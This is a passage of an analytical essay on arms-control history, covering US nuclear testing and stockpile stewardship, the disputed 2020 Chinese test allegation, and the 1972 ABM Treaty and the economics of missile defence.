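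Simulations also need measurements that the old tests did not provide. At Los Alamos, scientists implode full-scale models of the primary, with another metal in place of the plutonium, and photograph them with powerful X-rays. In Nevada they implode real plutonium in quantities too small to sustain a chain reaction. The Congressional Research Service counted 28 of these subcritical experiments between 1997 and August 2014.

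To study fusion, Livermore built the National Ignition Facility, which fires 192 lasers at a fuel pellet about a millimetre in radius. Von Hippel puts its cost at $3.5 billion. The best simulations of the 1990s indicated that the pellet would ignite, but tiny flaws and uneven laser light distorted it much more than scientists had expected, and the facility did not achieve ignition until December 2022. The errors in the simulations were awkward for a programme that depended on simulation, although part of the programme's purpose was to find such errors in a laboratory.

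Work on plutonium went better. Many experts had feared that helium from radioactive decay would gather into large voids and weaken the metal fairly quickly. Researchers found no such voids in old plutonium from the stockpile or in samples they had made age faster by adding a rapidly decaying isotope. In 2006 Los Alamos and Livermore estimated that most types of plutonium core would last at least 85 years. Reis and colleagues cautioned in 2016 that scientists still lacked complete data on how aged plutonium behaves when explosives crush it.

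The planners expected stewardship to cost $4 billion to $5 billion a year for ten years, about as much as the testing programme. Medalia counts $68.9 billion in appropriations for the fiscal years 1996 to 2008, an average of $5.3 billion a year. The research and technology part rose from $2 billion in 2019 to $4.2 billion in the 2026 budget request, according to Prager and Córdova Carrizales. By 2019 the Energy Department was spending well above Cold War levels on weapons, though the number of operational warheads had fallen by about 80 per cent. Von Hippel thinks it unfair to blame stewardship for all of this growth.

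### The JASON study of August 1995

By 1995 the nuclear powers were negotiating a test ban in Geneva and had to decide what would count as a test. The Clinton administration had proposed exempting hydronuclear tests, which release nuclear energy equal to less than four pounds of TNT. Some American officials wanted to allow explosions of several hundred tons. JASON, a group of independent scientists that advises the government, examined what tests of different sizes would add to confidence in the stockpile. Drell chaired the 14-member panel, which included experienced weapon designers.

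Drell, Cornwall and colleagues concluded in *Nuclear Testing* (1995) that the United States could have high confidence in its weapons, based on 50 years of experience and more than 1,000 tests, including about 150 of modern weapon types in the previous 20 years. They judged each type's performance margin adequate but recommended increasing it. Their conclusions about further tests depended on the size of the explosion.

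| Yield | What a test could show | The panel's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 4 pounds (hydronuclear) | Whether an accidental detonation of the explosive could cause a nuclear yield | No present or expected need |
| Up to 100 tons | How fission proceeds before boosting | Partial and possibly misleading |
| About 500 tons | Whether the boost gas ignites and starts to burn | Helps long-term confidence only if tests continue indefinitely |
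| More than about 10,000 tons | Whether a repaired primary reaches full yield and ignites the secondary | Possibly necessary after a very serious fault |

The panel described tests too small to start boosting as of "limited value". It took tests of about 500 tons more seriously, because designers could extrapolate from early boosting to the full yield of the primary. But a few years of such tests would not help much, because the main uncertainty was about parts that factories would remake decades later, perhaps by different methods. Checking those parts would require testing the remade weapons. A treaty that allowed those later tests would only limit the size of tests, so it would not be a comprehensive ban. Drell and colleagues gave 500-ton tests a lower priority than stewardship, which they considered essential whether or not small tests continued.

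The faults that had required nuclear tests came mostly from incomplete design work, and the panel believed the laboratories had corrected them. If a serious new fault did appear, tests with a yield of 500 tons would probably be too small to certify the repair. The panel therefore supported a permanent ban with a withdrawal clause, provided the United States was ready to use it.

All this assumed that the United States would keep a nuclear deterrent, continue to oppose nuclear proliferation, and design no new nuclear weapons. The last assumption matters most for the value of testing, because tests had mainly been used to develop new designs. The panel had found that tests added little to a proven arsenal, but this might not hold for a government that wanted a new kind of warhead.

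### Clinton's zero-yield decision

The laboratories valued small tests more highly than the panel did. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Siegfried Hecker's Interview*, recorded in 2001, the former Los Alamos director recalls a conference on the subject in Omaha in spring 1995. He thought one-kiloton tests could do most of what the laboratories needed, and that the benefit declined at lower yields. Los Alamos considered hydronuclear tests important for safety, but Livermore was less convinced. Most people at the conference favoured a limit of a few hundred tons.

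General John Shalikashvili, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, later asked the three directors whether they absolutely had to test to keep the existing weapons safe and reliable. Hecker answered that he could not say they had to, but he also could not promise that the weapons would stay safe and reliable without tests. Hecker believes Shalikashvili would have recommended testing if the directors had said yes.

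On 11 August 1995, a week after the release of the JASON study, Clinton announced that the United States would seek a "true zero yield" ban on all nuclear explosions (White House, *Statement by the President*, 1995).

Bell explained the reasoning to reporters in the White House's *Press Briefing by Special Assistant to the President for Defense Policy* (1995). All the agencies agreed that the country would not need to test once stewardship was fully in place, in about ten years. The Pentagon worried about a serious fault in an essential weapon before then, and wanted the treaty to allow 500-ton tests in that event. Bell said there was very little chance of negotiating such a treaty. Clinton promised instead that he would be prepared to leave the treaty if the need arose.

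This promise was one of six safeguards:

1. a stewardship programme with a broad range of experiments;
2. modern nuclear laboratories that could attract and keep scientists;
3. the basic ability to resume testing;
4. research on better ways to monitor the treaty;
5. better intelligence on other countries' nuclear programmes;
6. readiness to withdraw if the government could no longer certify a critical weapon without tests.

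Clinton's safeguards closely followed those of 1963. The White House issued its *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty Safeguards* (1997) when he sent the treaty to the Senate, and the second safeguard reuses much of the 1963 wording. The main change is in the first safeguard, which replaces underground testing with stewardship.

Clinton also introduced an annual certification, in which the secretaries of defence and energy would report whether the weapons were safe and reliable, with advice from the laboratory directors and the military commander responsible for nuclear forces. Hecker had warned officials that a director would find it very hard to go to the president and say he had lost confidence in a weapon. He credits Shalikashvili with the solution of asking the directors every year.

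The safeguards made withdrawal legally easy, but a president who withdrew would have faced serious political consequences. Hecker thought withdrawal would be exceedingly difficult in practice and understood that the decision meant the end of testing. He supported the decision on the condition that it included the safeguards, but insisted that he was not an advocate of the treaty.

### The critics of simulation

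In *Will America Remain a Nuclear Power?*, written for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Spring (1995) called Clinton's decision unilateral nuclear disarmament because he thought the stockpile could not be reliable without tests. He pointed out that an earlier panel under Drell had concluded in 1990 that tests were necessary. That panel studied warhead safety, and new safety features can need tests that existing designs do not, which may partly explain why the two panels reached different conclusions. Spring also argued that the United States could never replace the Minuteman III missile under a ban, but this objection was weaker because a new missile can carry an old warhead.

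He compared the ban with the renunciation of biological weapons, after which the Soviet Union kept building the weapons the United States had given up. But under a test ban the United States would keep its nuclear weapons, so a rival's secret tests would do comparable damage only if the rival learned something important from them. In *Statement on Comprehensive Nuclear Weapons Test Ban Negotiations* (1995), Clinton acknowledged that existing monitors could not reliably detect very small tests and promised research to improve them.

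The laboratories made a more technical objection, that American warheads had too little margin for error to last without testing because designers had refined them to get the greatest yield from the least weight. The laboratories wanted to design sturdier replacements. By 2008 most of the American nuclear weapons establishment had concluded that it understood the existing warheads well enough not to need replacements, partly because engineers had increased the margins by adding more boost gas.

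In 1999, shortly before the Senate rejected the treaty, Henry Kissinger, Brent Scowcroft and John Deutch wrote that the stewardship programme was not mature enough for anyone to judge whether it could replace testing. Reis, the programme's main architect, and his colleagues concede that this scepticism was arguably justified at the time. Kissinger had recommended giving up biological weapons 30 years earlier, when nobody needed a new technology to replace them.

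Hecker agreed with the critics that without tests, confidence in the weapons could never return to its old level, however good the computers became. But he thought the skill of the scientists mattered more than an occasional test. When a colleague asked him whether Israel's bombs worked, Hecker believed they did because Israel had capable people, even though it had tested once at most.

Prager and Córdova Carrizales criticise stewardship from the opposite direction. They see little need for such precise assurance, because they doubt that any enemy would gamble on thousands of American warheads failing. If they are right, the tests had even less military value than the JASON panel thought. They also call stewardship a "workaround" that gives the United States more knowledge than explosions did and may help it design new weapons. If so, the United States gave up less than it appeared to.

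### Whether stewardship replaced testing or paid for consent

The United States probably stopped testing in 1992 because it no longer wanted new warheads and Russia had stopped too. Simulation cannot explain the decision, because Congress imposed the moratorium almost a year before Reis began designing a replacement for testing, and in 1995 Clinton still had to admit that stewardship might fall short. In July 1993 Clinton judged the remaining benefits of testing smaller than the diplomatic harm, and he did not change his mind when China tested three months later.

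Stewardship mattered more in turning the pause into a permanent commitment. By 1995 Republicans controlled Congress, and Spring reports that on 4 August the Senate voted 56 to 44 to fund the kind of small tests Clinton was about to give up. The Pentagon also wanted such tests to be allowed. If the laboratory directors had said the arsenal would fail without tests, Clinton would have found it very hard to overrule them and might have retreated as Carter did.

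There is good evidence that money helped secure the laboratory directors' consent. Officials set a minimum budget and then let each director name the facilities his laboratory needed to support a ban. Livermore got its giant laser, which gave the laboratory a reason to exist when some in the administration considered it redundant. Hecker recalls that Reis used the test ban to argue for larger budgets, telling Congress in essence that if the government wanted both a ban and reliable bombs, it would have to pay for them. But Narath's remark to O'Leary is weaker evidence than it seems, because his laboratory, Sandia, did not design the nuclear parts of warheads and had less to lose from a ban than the other two.

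The stewardship money served the laboratories' interests, but it also paid for the people and equipment that made a ban technically plausible. The JASON panel, which did not rely only on the laboratories' word, thought the country needed a stewardship programme even if small tests continued. Hecker said he would choose strong laboratories without tests over weak ones with occasional tests, because only strong laboratories could solve an unexpected problem. Annual certification gave the directors a regular chance to say if the programme had failed.

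Low military value helped cause the American decision to accept a ban but was not sufficient. The value given up, v in the condition for accepting a ban, was small because the United States had a proven arsenal and wanted no new designs. The money saved, c, was close to nothing because stewardship cost about as much as testing. The political gain, p, was unusually large. In May 1995 the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty had extended it permanently and agreed to complete a test ban by 1996, and countries without nuclear weapons were pressing the nuclear powers to stop testing.

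The gain from other states' restraint, s, was also larger than in the case of biological weapons, because other countries could learn more from tests than the United States could. Hecker doubted that American restraint would influence Iraq, India or Pakistan, but he came to think the test ban's main effect was to freeze China's nuclear programme, which was smaller and less advanced than the American one.

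This advantage made the ban less attractive to countries that had run fewer tests. China and France carried out final tests before signing, and France exploded six devices in 1995 and 1996. The United States offered to share computer simulations with France, and Bell said the two countries would cooperate on keeping weapons reliable without tests. India had tested only once, in 1974, so it had little data for checking a simulation. It refused to sign in 1996, and its ambassador said that India could not accept limits on its capability while other countries would not commit to eliminating their nuclear weapons.

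## The test ban under strain, 1999–2026

India's refusal to sign the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty was enough on its own to keep the treaty from entering into force. The treaty lists 44 states that took part in the negotiations and had nuclear reactors, and all of them must ratify it before it takes effect, so each has a veto. Britain, Russia and China had insisted on a list that included India, Pakistan and Israel because they did not want to give up testing while those countries remained free to test.

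India had already blocked the text at the disarmament conference in Geneva, which decides by consensus. The treaty's supporters instead took it to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September 1996. IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026), an anniversary article from a physicians' movement against nuclear weapons, calls this an unusual ending to the negotiations.

By September 2026, 188 states had signed the treaty and 179 had ratified it, most recently Tonga, according to *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026), an article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) lists the nine states whose ratification is still required. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified. India, Pakistan and North Korea have done neither, and Russia revoked its ratification in 2023.

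Governments have largely obeyed the treaty anyway. AP's *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning* (2026) reports that Robert Floyd, who runs the treaty's monitoring organisation, counts more than 2,000 tests before the treaty opened for signature and fewer than a dozen since, six of them by North Korea.

A state that has signed a treaty but not ratified it still has a legal duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose. According to the Arms Control Association's *Reinforcing the Prohibition on Nuclear Explosive Testing and the CTBT* (2026), the five permanent members of the Security Council said in 2016 that any nuclear test would defeat the purpose of the test ban treaty. But a signatory can end this duty by making clear that it will not become a party. Until the treaty enters into force, inspectors also have no right to visit a suspect site, so the treaty depends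 on more than 300 monitoring stations and laboratories, which detected every North Korean test.

### The tests of 1998 and the Senate vote of 1999

India tested several nuclear devices in May 1998, and Pakistan followed later that month. Neither had signed the treaty, so the tests did not violate it. Both governments wanted to show that they had working weapons, which the United States had no need to do. Indian scientists said the results would help them simulate explosions by computer, and India then declared a moratorium on testing. Two years earlier, France and China had also tested until they were ready to stop.

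The Indian tests also removed the legal ban on American testing, because the 1992 moratorium law lifts the ban once a foreign state tests (Congressional Research Service, *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests*, 2025). American presidents since 1998 have therefore refrained from testing by choice.

On 13 October 1999 the Senate rejected the treaty, with 48 votes in favour, 51 against and one "present". Ratification needed 67. *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), Philipp Rombach's paper for the German foreign-policy institute SWP, reports that senators objected that the arsenal might not stay safe and reliable, and that nobody could fully verify a ban in Russia and China. Clinton's safeguards did not overcome these objections. The 1963 treaty had allowed underground testing, but under this one senators would have had to rely on a stewardship programme that was only six years old.

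Party politics contributed too. Only four Republicans voted for the treaty, although 62 senators from both parties had signed a letter asking to postpone the vote.

No later president has asked the Senate to vote again, and none has conducted a nuclear test. The United States stopped testing because tests had little value, but that was not enough to persuade the Senate to accept a permanent ban. A president who forgoes testing for a year gives up only what tests would add that year, while senators voting on a permanent treaty also have to consider what tests might add decades later, when the warheads are older and rivals may be stronger.

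### Russia's withdrawal and Trump's instruction

Russia revoked its ratification in November 2023, during its war in Ukraine, and said it wanted the same status as the United States. It remained a signatory and promised not to test unless the United States did. The following month it completed its 32-facility part of the monitoring network. A government about to test would have had little reason to finish the stations that would detect the test, so the revocation looks more like a political protest than preparation for a test.

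On 29 October 2025 President Trump wrote on social media that, because of other countries' testing programmes, he had told the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis". His meaning was unclear. In the podcast *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, Lewis and Stein (2025) pointed out that the Energy Department, not the Pentagon, conducts nuclear explosions. Russia had just announced trials of a nuclear-powered missile and torpedo, so they thought Trump might have meant missile tests, which the Pentagon does conduct.

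Trump's officials gave different explanations. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, called "resuming testing" a responsible way to know that the weapons work. Losey (2025) reports in *Experts* that the energy secretary, Chris Wright, said a few days later that the planned tests were "not nuclear explosions" and would check the other parts of a weapon. Trump repeated the idea of testing several times, and the government had still not clarified its position by autumn 2026.

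President Putin answered that Russia would test if the United States did, and ordered officials to prepare the Arctic test site at Novaya Zemlya in case that happened. In November 2026 the Russian diplomat Mikhail Ulyanov urged every nuclear power to keep its moratorium, but said it would be "too optimistic" to rule out new tests, according to Digi24's *Avertismentul Moscovei privind testele nucleare*. By then nobody had announced a nuclear explosion since North Korea's test in 2017.

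### The charge against China

On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, an American under secretary of state, told the Geneva disarmament conference that China had secretly carried out nuclear explosions, including one on 22 June 2020. He said China had also prepared for tests with yields "in the hundreds of tons". The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* calls this the first direct American accusation that China had violated its obligations as a signatory. Reuters' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* reports that China called the accusation "entirely unfounded" and an attempt to invent excuses for American tests.

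The published evidence is a small seismic signal. *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (Brumfiel, 2026) reports that a station in Kazakhstan recorded a magnitude 2.75 event at China's Lop Nur test site, about 450 miles away. The signal had two parts, 12 seconds apart. American officials say China muffled the explosion by decoupling, or setting off the device in a large underground chamber so that less of the shock reaches the surrounding rock.

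The State Department estimates that the signal corresponds to a 10-ton explosion in close contact with rock. Decoupling can weaken a signal by a factor of at least 20 to 40, so Rombach calculates that a decoupled explosion would have had a yield of at least 200 to 400 tons. He argues that this is too much for the experiments the treaty allows and strongly suggests a nuclear explosion. He thinks the second part of the signal came from the chamber collapsing.

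His argument is partly circular. The higher yield follows only if China used a chamber, so it cannot also be evidence that China used one. Without a chamber, the same signal fits an explosion of about 10 tons, which could have been chemical. Two earthquakes close together could also produce the pair of signals, as *Science* noted in a report that Law in Action's *Can it Be An Earthquake?* reproduces. American officials reject that explanation. The test-ban organisation said the data were insufficient to support the charge, according to National Herald's *US official alleges covert Chinese nuclear test in 2020*. Rombach also calls the evidence inconclusive, but he wants Germany to take the charge seriously.

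The lack of proof does not clear China, because the monitoring network reliably detects explosions only above 500 to 1,000 tons. A muffled explosion of 400 tons would look like one of 10 to 20 tons, so the network might miss it. Kommersant, however, takes Floyd's praise of the network's sensitivity as a hint that it would have caught any Chinese or Russian tests.

Satellite images show that China built tunnels, roads and explosives stores at Lop Nur between 2020 and 2024. Russia and the United States have done similar work at their own sites. CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* compared images from before and after the day of the alleged test and found the allegation "difficult to verify".

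On 30 September 2026 the United States ran an experiment to improve its ability to recognise such tests. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department's warhead agency, set off chemical explosives in a Nevada tunnel and recorded the shock, sound, electromagnetic signals and escaping tracer gases. NNSA (2026) says the experiment focused on decoupled explosions. Türkiye Gazetesi's *ABD'den nükleer test hamlesi! Yerin 300 metre altında patlattılar* reports that the agency's deputy head, Matthew Napoli, described a very large cavity 1,000 feet down. Kommersant had suggested before the experiment that better American detectors would let Washington declare that a rival had tested first, without relying on the international network. That is possible, but the 2020 signal also gave the United States a good technical reason for the experiment.

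Site visits would help more. The Biden administration invited Chinese and Russian observers to Nevada, but both governments declined. *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the Trump administration was pressing China for reciprocal visits to nuclear sites.

If the American charge is true, China cheated much as the Soviet Union did under the Biological Weapons Convention. If it is false, China has refrained from testing for 30 years, even though it perhaps has more to gain from testing than any other nuclear power.

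### Who would learn most from new tests

The table gives the number of tests by each country, counting explosions set off together as one test. The last column is a judgement based on each country's test record and weapons programme.

| Country | Tests | Position on the treaty | Value of more tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,054 | Signed, not ratified | Low for existing warheads, higher for new designs |
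| Russia | 715 | Signed, revoked ratification | Moderate, because its simulations are weaker than American ones |
| France | 210 | Ratified | Low |
| Britain | 45 | Ratified | Low, and it has no test site |
| China | 45 | Signed, not ratified | High |
| India | 3 | Not signed | High, especially for its hydrogen bomb |
| Pakistan | 2 | Not signed | High |
| North Korea | 6 | Not signed | High, especially for smaller warheads |

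China has carried out fewer than one-twentieth as many tests as the United States, and with poorer instruments, so it has less data for checking its simulations. Rombach reports that its arsenal has grown from 300 to 600 warheads in recent years and may reach 1,500 by 2035. He thinks tests could help China make smaller warheads that survive better in flight, and low-yield weapons for a war over Taiwan. The value of testing to China has therefore probably risen since 1996, whatever happened at Lop Nur.

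India's case is similar on a smaller scale. K. Santhanam, a defence scientist who had helped run the 1998 tests, said in 2009 that the hydrogen bomb had fallen well short of its intended yield. Indian officials denied this, but only another test could settle the question fully.

The ban still benefits the United States mainly by restraining other countries, and China's growing needs have probably made that benefit larger than it was in 1995. If every country resumed testing, America's rivals would narrow its lead. Most specialists share this view, according to Rombach. In 2024 the head of the NNSA said there were "no technical reasons" for the United States to test.

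### New warheads and the assumptions of 1995

The JASON panel of 1995 assumed that the United States would design no new nuclear weapons, but the NNSA is now developing the W93, a new warhead for submarine missiles. It has also begun to make new plutonium cores for the W87-1, a warhead for land-based missiles. Remade parts such as these cores were the panel's main long-term worry.

The NNSA says it can certify the new W93 warhead without nuclear tests because its nuclear parts will draw on designs that the laboratories tested before 1992. Simulations become less reliable as designers move away from devices whose explosions scientists measured, for example to save weight or to change the shape of the core. The United States can therefore keep the value of testing low by staying close to tested designs. A government that wanted a radically new warhead would have more to gain from testing, and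 some analysts quoted by the Congressional Research Service fear that new designs will lead to demands for tests.

The laboratories also know far more than they did in 1995. They have carried out 34 subcritical experiments and plan to conduct three a year by the end of the decade. Rombach argues that old tests mainly showed that a weapon worked, while the newer methods show why.

### The case for resuming tests

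Supporters of testing reply that the plutonium is ageing, that the simulations still depend on Cold War data, and that enemies may stop fearing weapons the United States has not exploded for more than 30 years. In 2024 a former Trump official argued that the United States should test new weapons to keep "technical and numerical superiority" over the Chinese and Russian stockpiles combined. Tests might help with technical superiority but would not increase the number of warheads.

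Some officials in Trump's first term saw a nuclear test as a way to push China into negotiating limits on nuclear weapons. The tactic would probably have failed, because China would gain from an end to the moratorium and so had little reason to make concessions to prevent it. Rombach says experts and officials in the White House soon dismissed the idea as impractical.

Palmer Luckey, the founder of the arms company Anduril, made a different argument in November 2026. He said that models of how a nuclear explosion damages electronics date from a time when transistors were thousands of times larger, so nobody knows which phones, power stations or weapons would keep working. According to Townhall's *Here's Why Palmer Luckey Thinks the US Needs to Start Testing Nuclear* (2026), he said he was not confident his own company's products would survive. Rombach concedes that models of electromagnetic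 pulses remain uncertain but considers this irrelevant to the debate about testing.

Luckey has identified a real gap, but underground tests would fill only part of it. They can expose electronics to radiation, but they cannot reproduce the pulse that forms when radiation from an explosion high above the Earth strikes the upper atmosphere. A test in space could, but it would violate the 1963 treaty. Engineers can generate similar pulses on a smaller scale without a nuclear explosion.

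The Energy Department has not funded readiness to test as a separate programme since 2010, even though readiness was one of the safeguards Clinton promised in 1995. Rombach estimates that the United States would need six to ten months to prepare a simple explosion with few instruments, two to three years for a fully instrumented one, and up to five years for tests of new designs. A quick test would therefore send a political message, but scientists would learn little from it, and Russia and China might respond with tests of their own before the United States had learned anything useful.

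## The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the return of missile defence

The United States could resume nuclear tests at any time but so far has not. Its restraint in missile defence ended in 2002, when it withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (ABM Treaty) of 1972. Under the treaty, it and the Soviet Union had promised not to defend their whole territory against each other's long-range missiles. American leaders accepted this partly because they believed such a defence would fail against a large Soviet attack. The United States withdrew so that it could build a defence against a much smaller attack.

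### Why missile defence looked poor by 1972

An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) fires its engines for three to five minutes and then releases a warhead, which coasts through space for about 20 minutes before falling on its target. Defenders in the 1960s planned to track the warhead by radar and explode a nuclear-armed interceptor near it. The American interceptors were Spartan, which would attack warheads in space, and Sprint, which would attack the remaining ones in the last seconds of their fall.

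Decoys were a cheap countermeasure. In space, with no air to slow it, a light balloon follows the same path as a heavy warhead, and a metal coating can make it look much the same to a radar. The two separate when they enter the atmosphere, where the balloon slows down and burns up. But a defender who waits for this has only seconds to fire and can protect only a small area around each battery.

By 1970 the United States was also putting several warheads on one missile, each with its own target, and it expected the Soviet Union to follow. American planners had developed them partly to overwhelm the defence the Soviet Union was building around Moscow, since a single missile could now use up several interceptors.

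The radars were probably the weakest part of the system. They were huge and expensive, so a defender could afford only a few, and an attacker could aim its first warheads at them. The attacker could also blind them with a nuclear explosion at high altitude, which leaves a cloud of electrically charged gas that blocks radar. The defender's own nuclear interceptors could blind them in the same way.

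All this made defence more expensive than attack. Strategists compare the two using the cost-exchange ratio, which is what the defender pays to stop one more warhead divided by what the attacker pays to add one. If the ratio is well above one, an attacker with enough money can always add enough warheads to restore the damage it expects to do, and the defender will have spent its money without becoming safer.

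### The same defence against a thousand warheads and against ten

The numbers in this example are invented. A defender owns 100 interceptors. Each costs $30 million, including its share of the radars, for a total of $3 billion. Each interceptor has an 80 per cent chance of destroying its target. An enemy with large missiles can add a warhead to them for $10 million.

If this enemy launches 1,000 warheads, the defender can fire at only 100 of them. It stops about 80, and the other 920 are more than enough to destroy the country. The enemy can also add 80 warheads for $800 million, about a quarter of the $3 billion the defender has spent. The defender has no interceptors left to fire at the extra warheads, so 1,000 get through, as many as if it had no defence.

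Now suppose a small state launches ten warheads. The defender fires four interceptors at each and keeps 60 in reserve. The chance that all four miss a given warhead is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.0016, so the chance of stopping all ten is about 98 per cent. The small state would need more than 25 warheads to force the defender to fire fewer than four at each, and it might have to build a separate missile for every warhead.

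Decoys can spoil this result. If each of the ten missiles also releases nine decoys that the radars cannot tell from a warhead, the defender faces 100 objects and can fire only once at each.

| Attack | Interceptors fired at each target | Warheads expected to get through | Chance that none gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 warheads | 1, at only 100 of them | 920 | Practically none |
| 10 warheads | 4 | Fewer than 1 | 98 per cent |
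| 10 warheads with 90 good decoys | 1 | 2 | 11 per cent |

The calculation assumes that the interceptors miss independently. A design fault or a blinded radar could make all four miss, so the 98 per cent is optimistic. Even so, the same equipment has almost no marginal military value against the large arsenal and perhaps a great deal against the small one. Its value against the small one depends mainly on whether the attacker can make good decoys.

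### The fight over Safeguard

American officials had made this distinction between opponents before the treaty. In September 1967 Robert McNamara, President Johnson's defence secretary, argued in a speech that a $40 billion defence against the Soviet Union would be futile, because the Soviets would add missiles in response. He then announced a system called Sentinel, costing about $5 billion, to defend against the small force that China was expected to build.

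The physicists Hans Bethe and Richard Garwin challenged even this limited plan in a March 1968 article for *Scientific American*. Bethe had led the theoretical work on the atomic bomb at Los Alamos, and Garwin had helped to design the first hydrogen bomb. They explained how an attacker could defeat Sentinel with decoys, radar-reflecting wire and high-altitude explosions, and argued that China could do this too. They also warned that the Soviet Union would respond to an American system by expanding its arsenal. These arguments were familiar inside the government, but the article brought them to the public, and the two men's work on nuclear weapons gave the arguments credibility.

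Many opponents had the simpler objection that the Army planned to put nuclear interceptors near large cities, and residents of several suburbs did not want them there. President Nixon suspended Sentinel early in 1969 and in March replaced it with Safeguard, which used much the same equipment but would mainly protect American missile silos in thinly populated states. Defending silos was easier because it only required enough missiles to survive to retaliate, while a defence of cities would fail if a few warheads got through.

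The Senate nearly stopped Safeguard on 6 August 1969. An amendment to deny it money failed in a 50–50 tie, with Vice President Spiro Agnew also voting against it. A milder amendment, which would have allowed research but no deployment, lost 51 to 49.

The administration increasingly defended the programme as a bargaining chip in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks. It told senators that the Soviet Union would concede less if Congress had already cancelled the American system. This was probably true to some extent. Soviet negotiators wanted to limit defences first and leave offensive missiles for later. The Americans insisted on dealing with both, and they could withhold limits on Safeguard until the Soviet Union agreed. A weapon of doubtful use in war can still be useful in a negotiation if the other side worries that it will improve. The United States had already given up this kind of leverage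 in the case of biological weapons.

### What the treaty allowed

Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the ABM Treaty in Moscow on 26 May 1972. The Senate approved it by 88 votes to 2, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Golden Dome* (2025).

The treaty, as summarised in Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*, permitted each country two defended areas, one around its capital and one around a field of ICBMs. Each area could have no more than 100 interceptors and 100 launchers, and the two had to be at least 1,300 kilometres apart so that they could not merge into a regional defence. The parties could not build launchers that reloaded rapidly or fired more than one interceptor at a time, and they could not upgrade anti-aircraft missiles to stop ballistic ones. They also promised not to develop, test or deploy defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on vehicles.

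The treaty had special rules for radars because they took years to build. A country secretly planning a nationwide defence could produce interceptors fairly quickly, but it would need the radars first. The treaty required each country to put new early-warning radars on its borders, facing outward, where they could warn of an attack but would be poorly placed to guide interceptors over the interior. Each side used its own satellites and other intelligence to check the other's compliance, which was much easier for large radars than for biological weapons. A joint commission discussed complaints.

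The two governments were less willing to limit the offensive missiles they relied on, which worked well, than missile defences, which seemed to work badly. The ABM Treaty had no expiry date. The State Department (1972) told Nixon that the accompanying Interim Agreement on offensive arms was "limited in scope and time". The agreement froze the number of missile launchers for five years but did not limit the warheads on each missile, and both sides went on adding them.

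Even the permitted defences were more than the United States wanted. Congress would not pay for a system around Washington, and in a protocol signed in July 1974 the two countries reduced the allowance to one area each. The Soviet Union chose to defend Moscow, and the United States chose a missile field near Grand Forks, North Dakota.

The American site became fully operational on 1 October 1975. The House of Representatives voted to close it the next day, and the Army shut it down in early 1976, after spending about $6 billion on Safeguard. Soviet missiles with several warheads could now easily overwhelm the site's 100 interceptors, and its radars were still vulnerable. The treaty allowed the United States to keep the site indefinitely, so the closure is strong evidence that the United States placed little value on the system.

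### Whether the superpowers thought defence useless or feared it

The strategist Bernard Brodie took the treaty as evidence for the low-value explanation. In a 1976 article, cited in Michael Krepon's essay for the Stimson Center, he called the treaty a prime example of not wasting money on expensive and technically deficient weapons. He doubted that arms control could do much to reduce the risk of war and thought its most convincing purpose was to save money.

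Scharre and Lamberth include missile defences among the weapons that states have tried to regulate because they could cause instability in a crisis. On this view, each side accepted limits because it feared that the other's defence would work. A country that felt protected by its defences might be tempted to strike first, and its rival would build more missiles to get through them.

Both explanations can be true, because a defence that is nearly worthless against a full attack could still be valuable to a country that attacks first. Suppose that the defender in the invented example strikes first and destroys 990 of its enemy's 1,000 warheads on the ground. The enemy can retaliate with only ten, and the same 100 interceptors might work well against those. Neither superpower could be confident of destroying 99 per cent of the other's forces, especially its submarines, but it is military planners'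 job to consider such cases.

Nixon gave both reasons when he announced Safeguard in 1969. He said that the heaviest system his advisers had considered could not prevent catastrophic American losses in an all-out Soviet attack, and that it "might look to an opponent like the prelude to an offensive strategy". The Congressional Research Service similarly reports that the Johnson and Nixon administrations judged defence against a large attack infeasible and preferred negotiations that would reduce Soviet incentives to strike first or build more missiles.

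The low military value of missile defences seems to explain more of the American decision than of the Soviet one, which seems to owe more to fear of American defences. In 1967 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, argued that missile defences saved lives, but within a few years his government was pressing hard to limit them. By then the United States had begun to build its own system, with better electronics than Soviet industry could produce. Too few Soviet officials' papers are available to prove that the American system changed their minds. American officials also had some fears, since they insisted on the rule against turning anti-aircraft missiles into missile defences.

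In the condition for accepting a ban, v was low for the United States, but s was higher than one would expect for a weapon that both sides considered poor. Even a bad Soviet defence forced American planners to buy more warheads to be sure of getting through, and they could not tell how good it might become. The money saved, c, was also large. These gains help explain why the superpowers signed a detailed treaty on missile defence instead of neglecting it, as governments tend to do with weapons that do not work.

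### Agreed Statement D and the Strategic Defense Initiative

The negotiators knew that other technologies, such as lasers, might one day replace radars and interceptor missiles. Under Agreed Statement D, one of several understandings attached to the treaty, the parties would discuss specific limits if either side created systems "based on other physical principles" that could replace interceptors, launchers or radars. The negotiators foresaw that unknown technology would need rules but left those rules for later. Limits on AI would face the same difficulty of covering technology that is not yet known.

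For a decade nobody had much reason to argue about this statement. Then on 23 March 1983, President Reagan announced what became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme meant to make nuclear missiles obsolete. It explored lasers, particle beams and interceptors in orbit. Some of its supporters hoped to destroy missiles while their engines were still burning, before they could release warheads and decoys.

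SDI eventually needed tests in space, which the treaty appeared to forbid. In October 1985 Reagan's national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, said on television that the treaty allowed countries to develop and test systems based on new physical principles and banned only deploying them. Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, supplied the legal argument for this interpretation.

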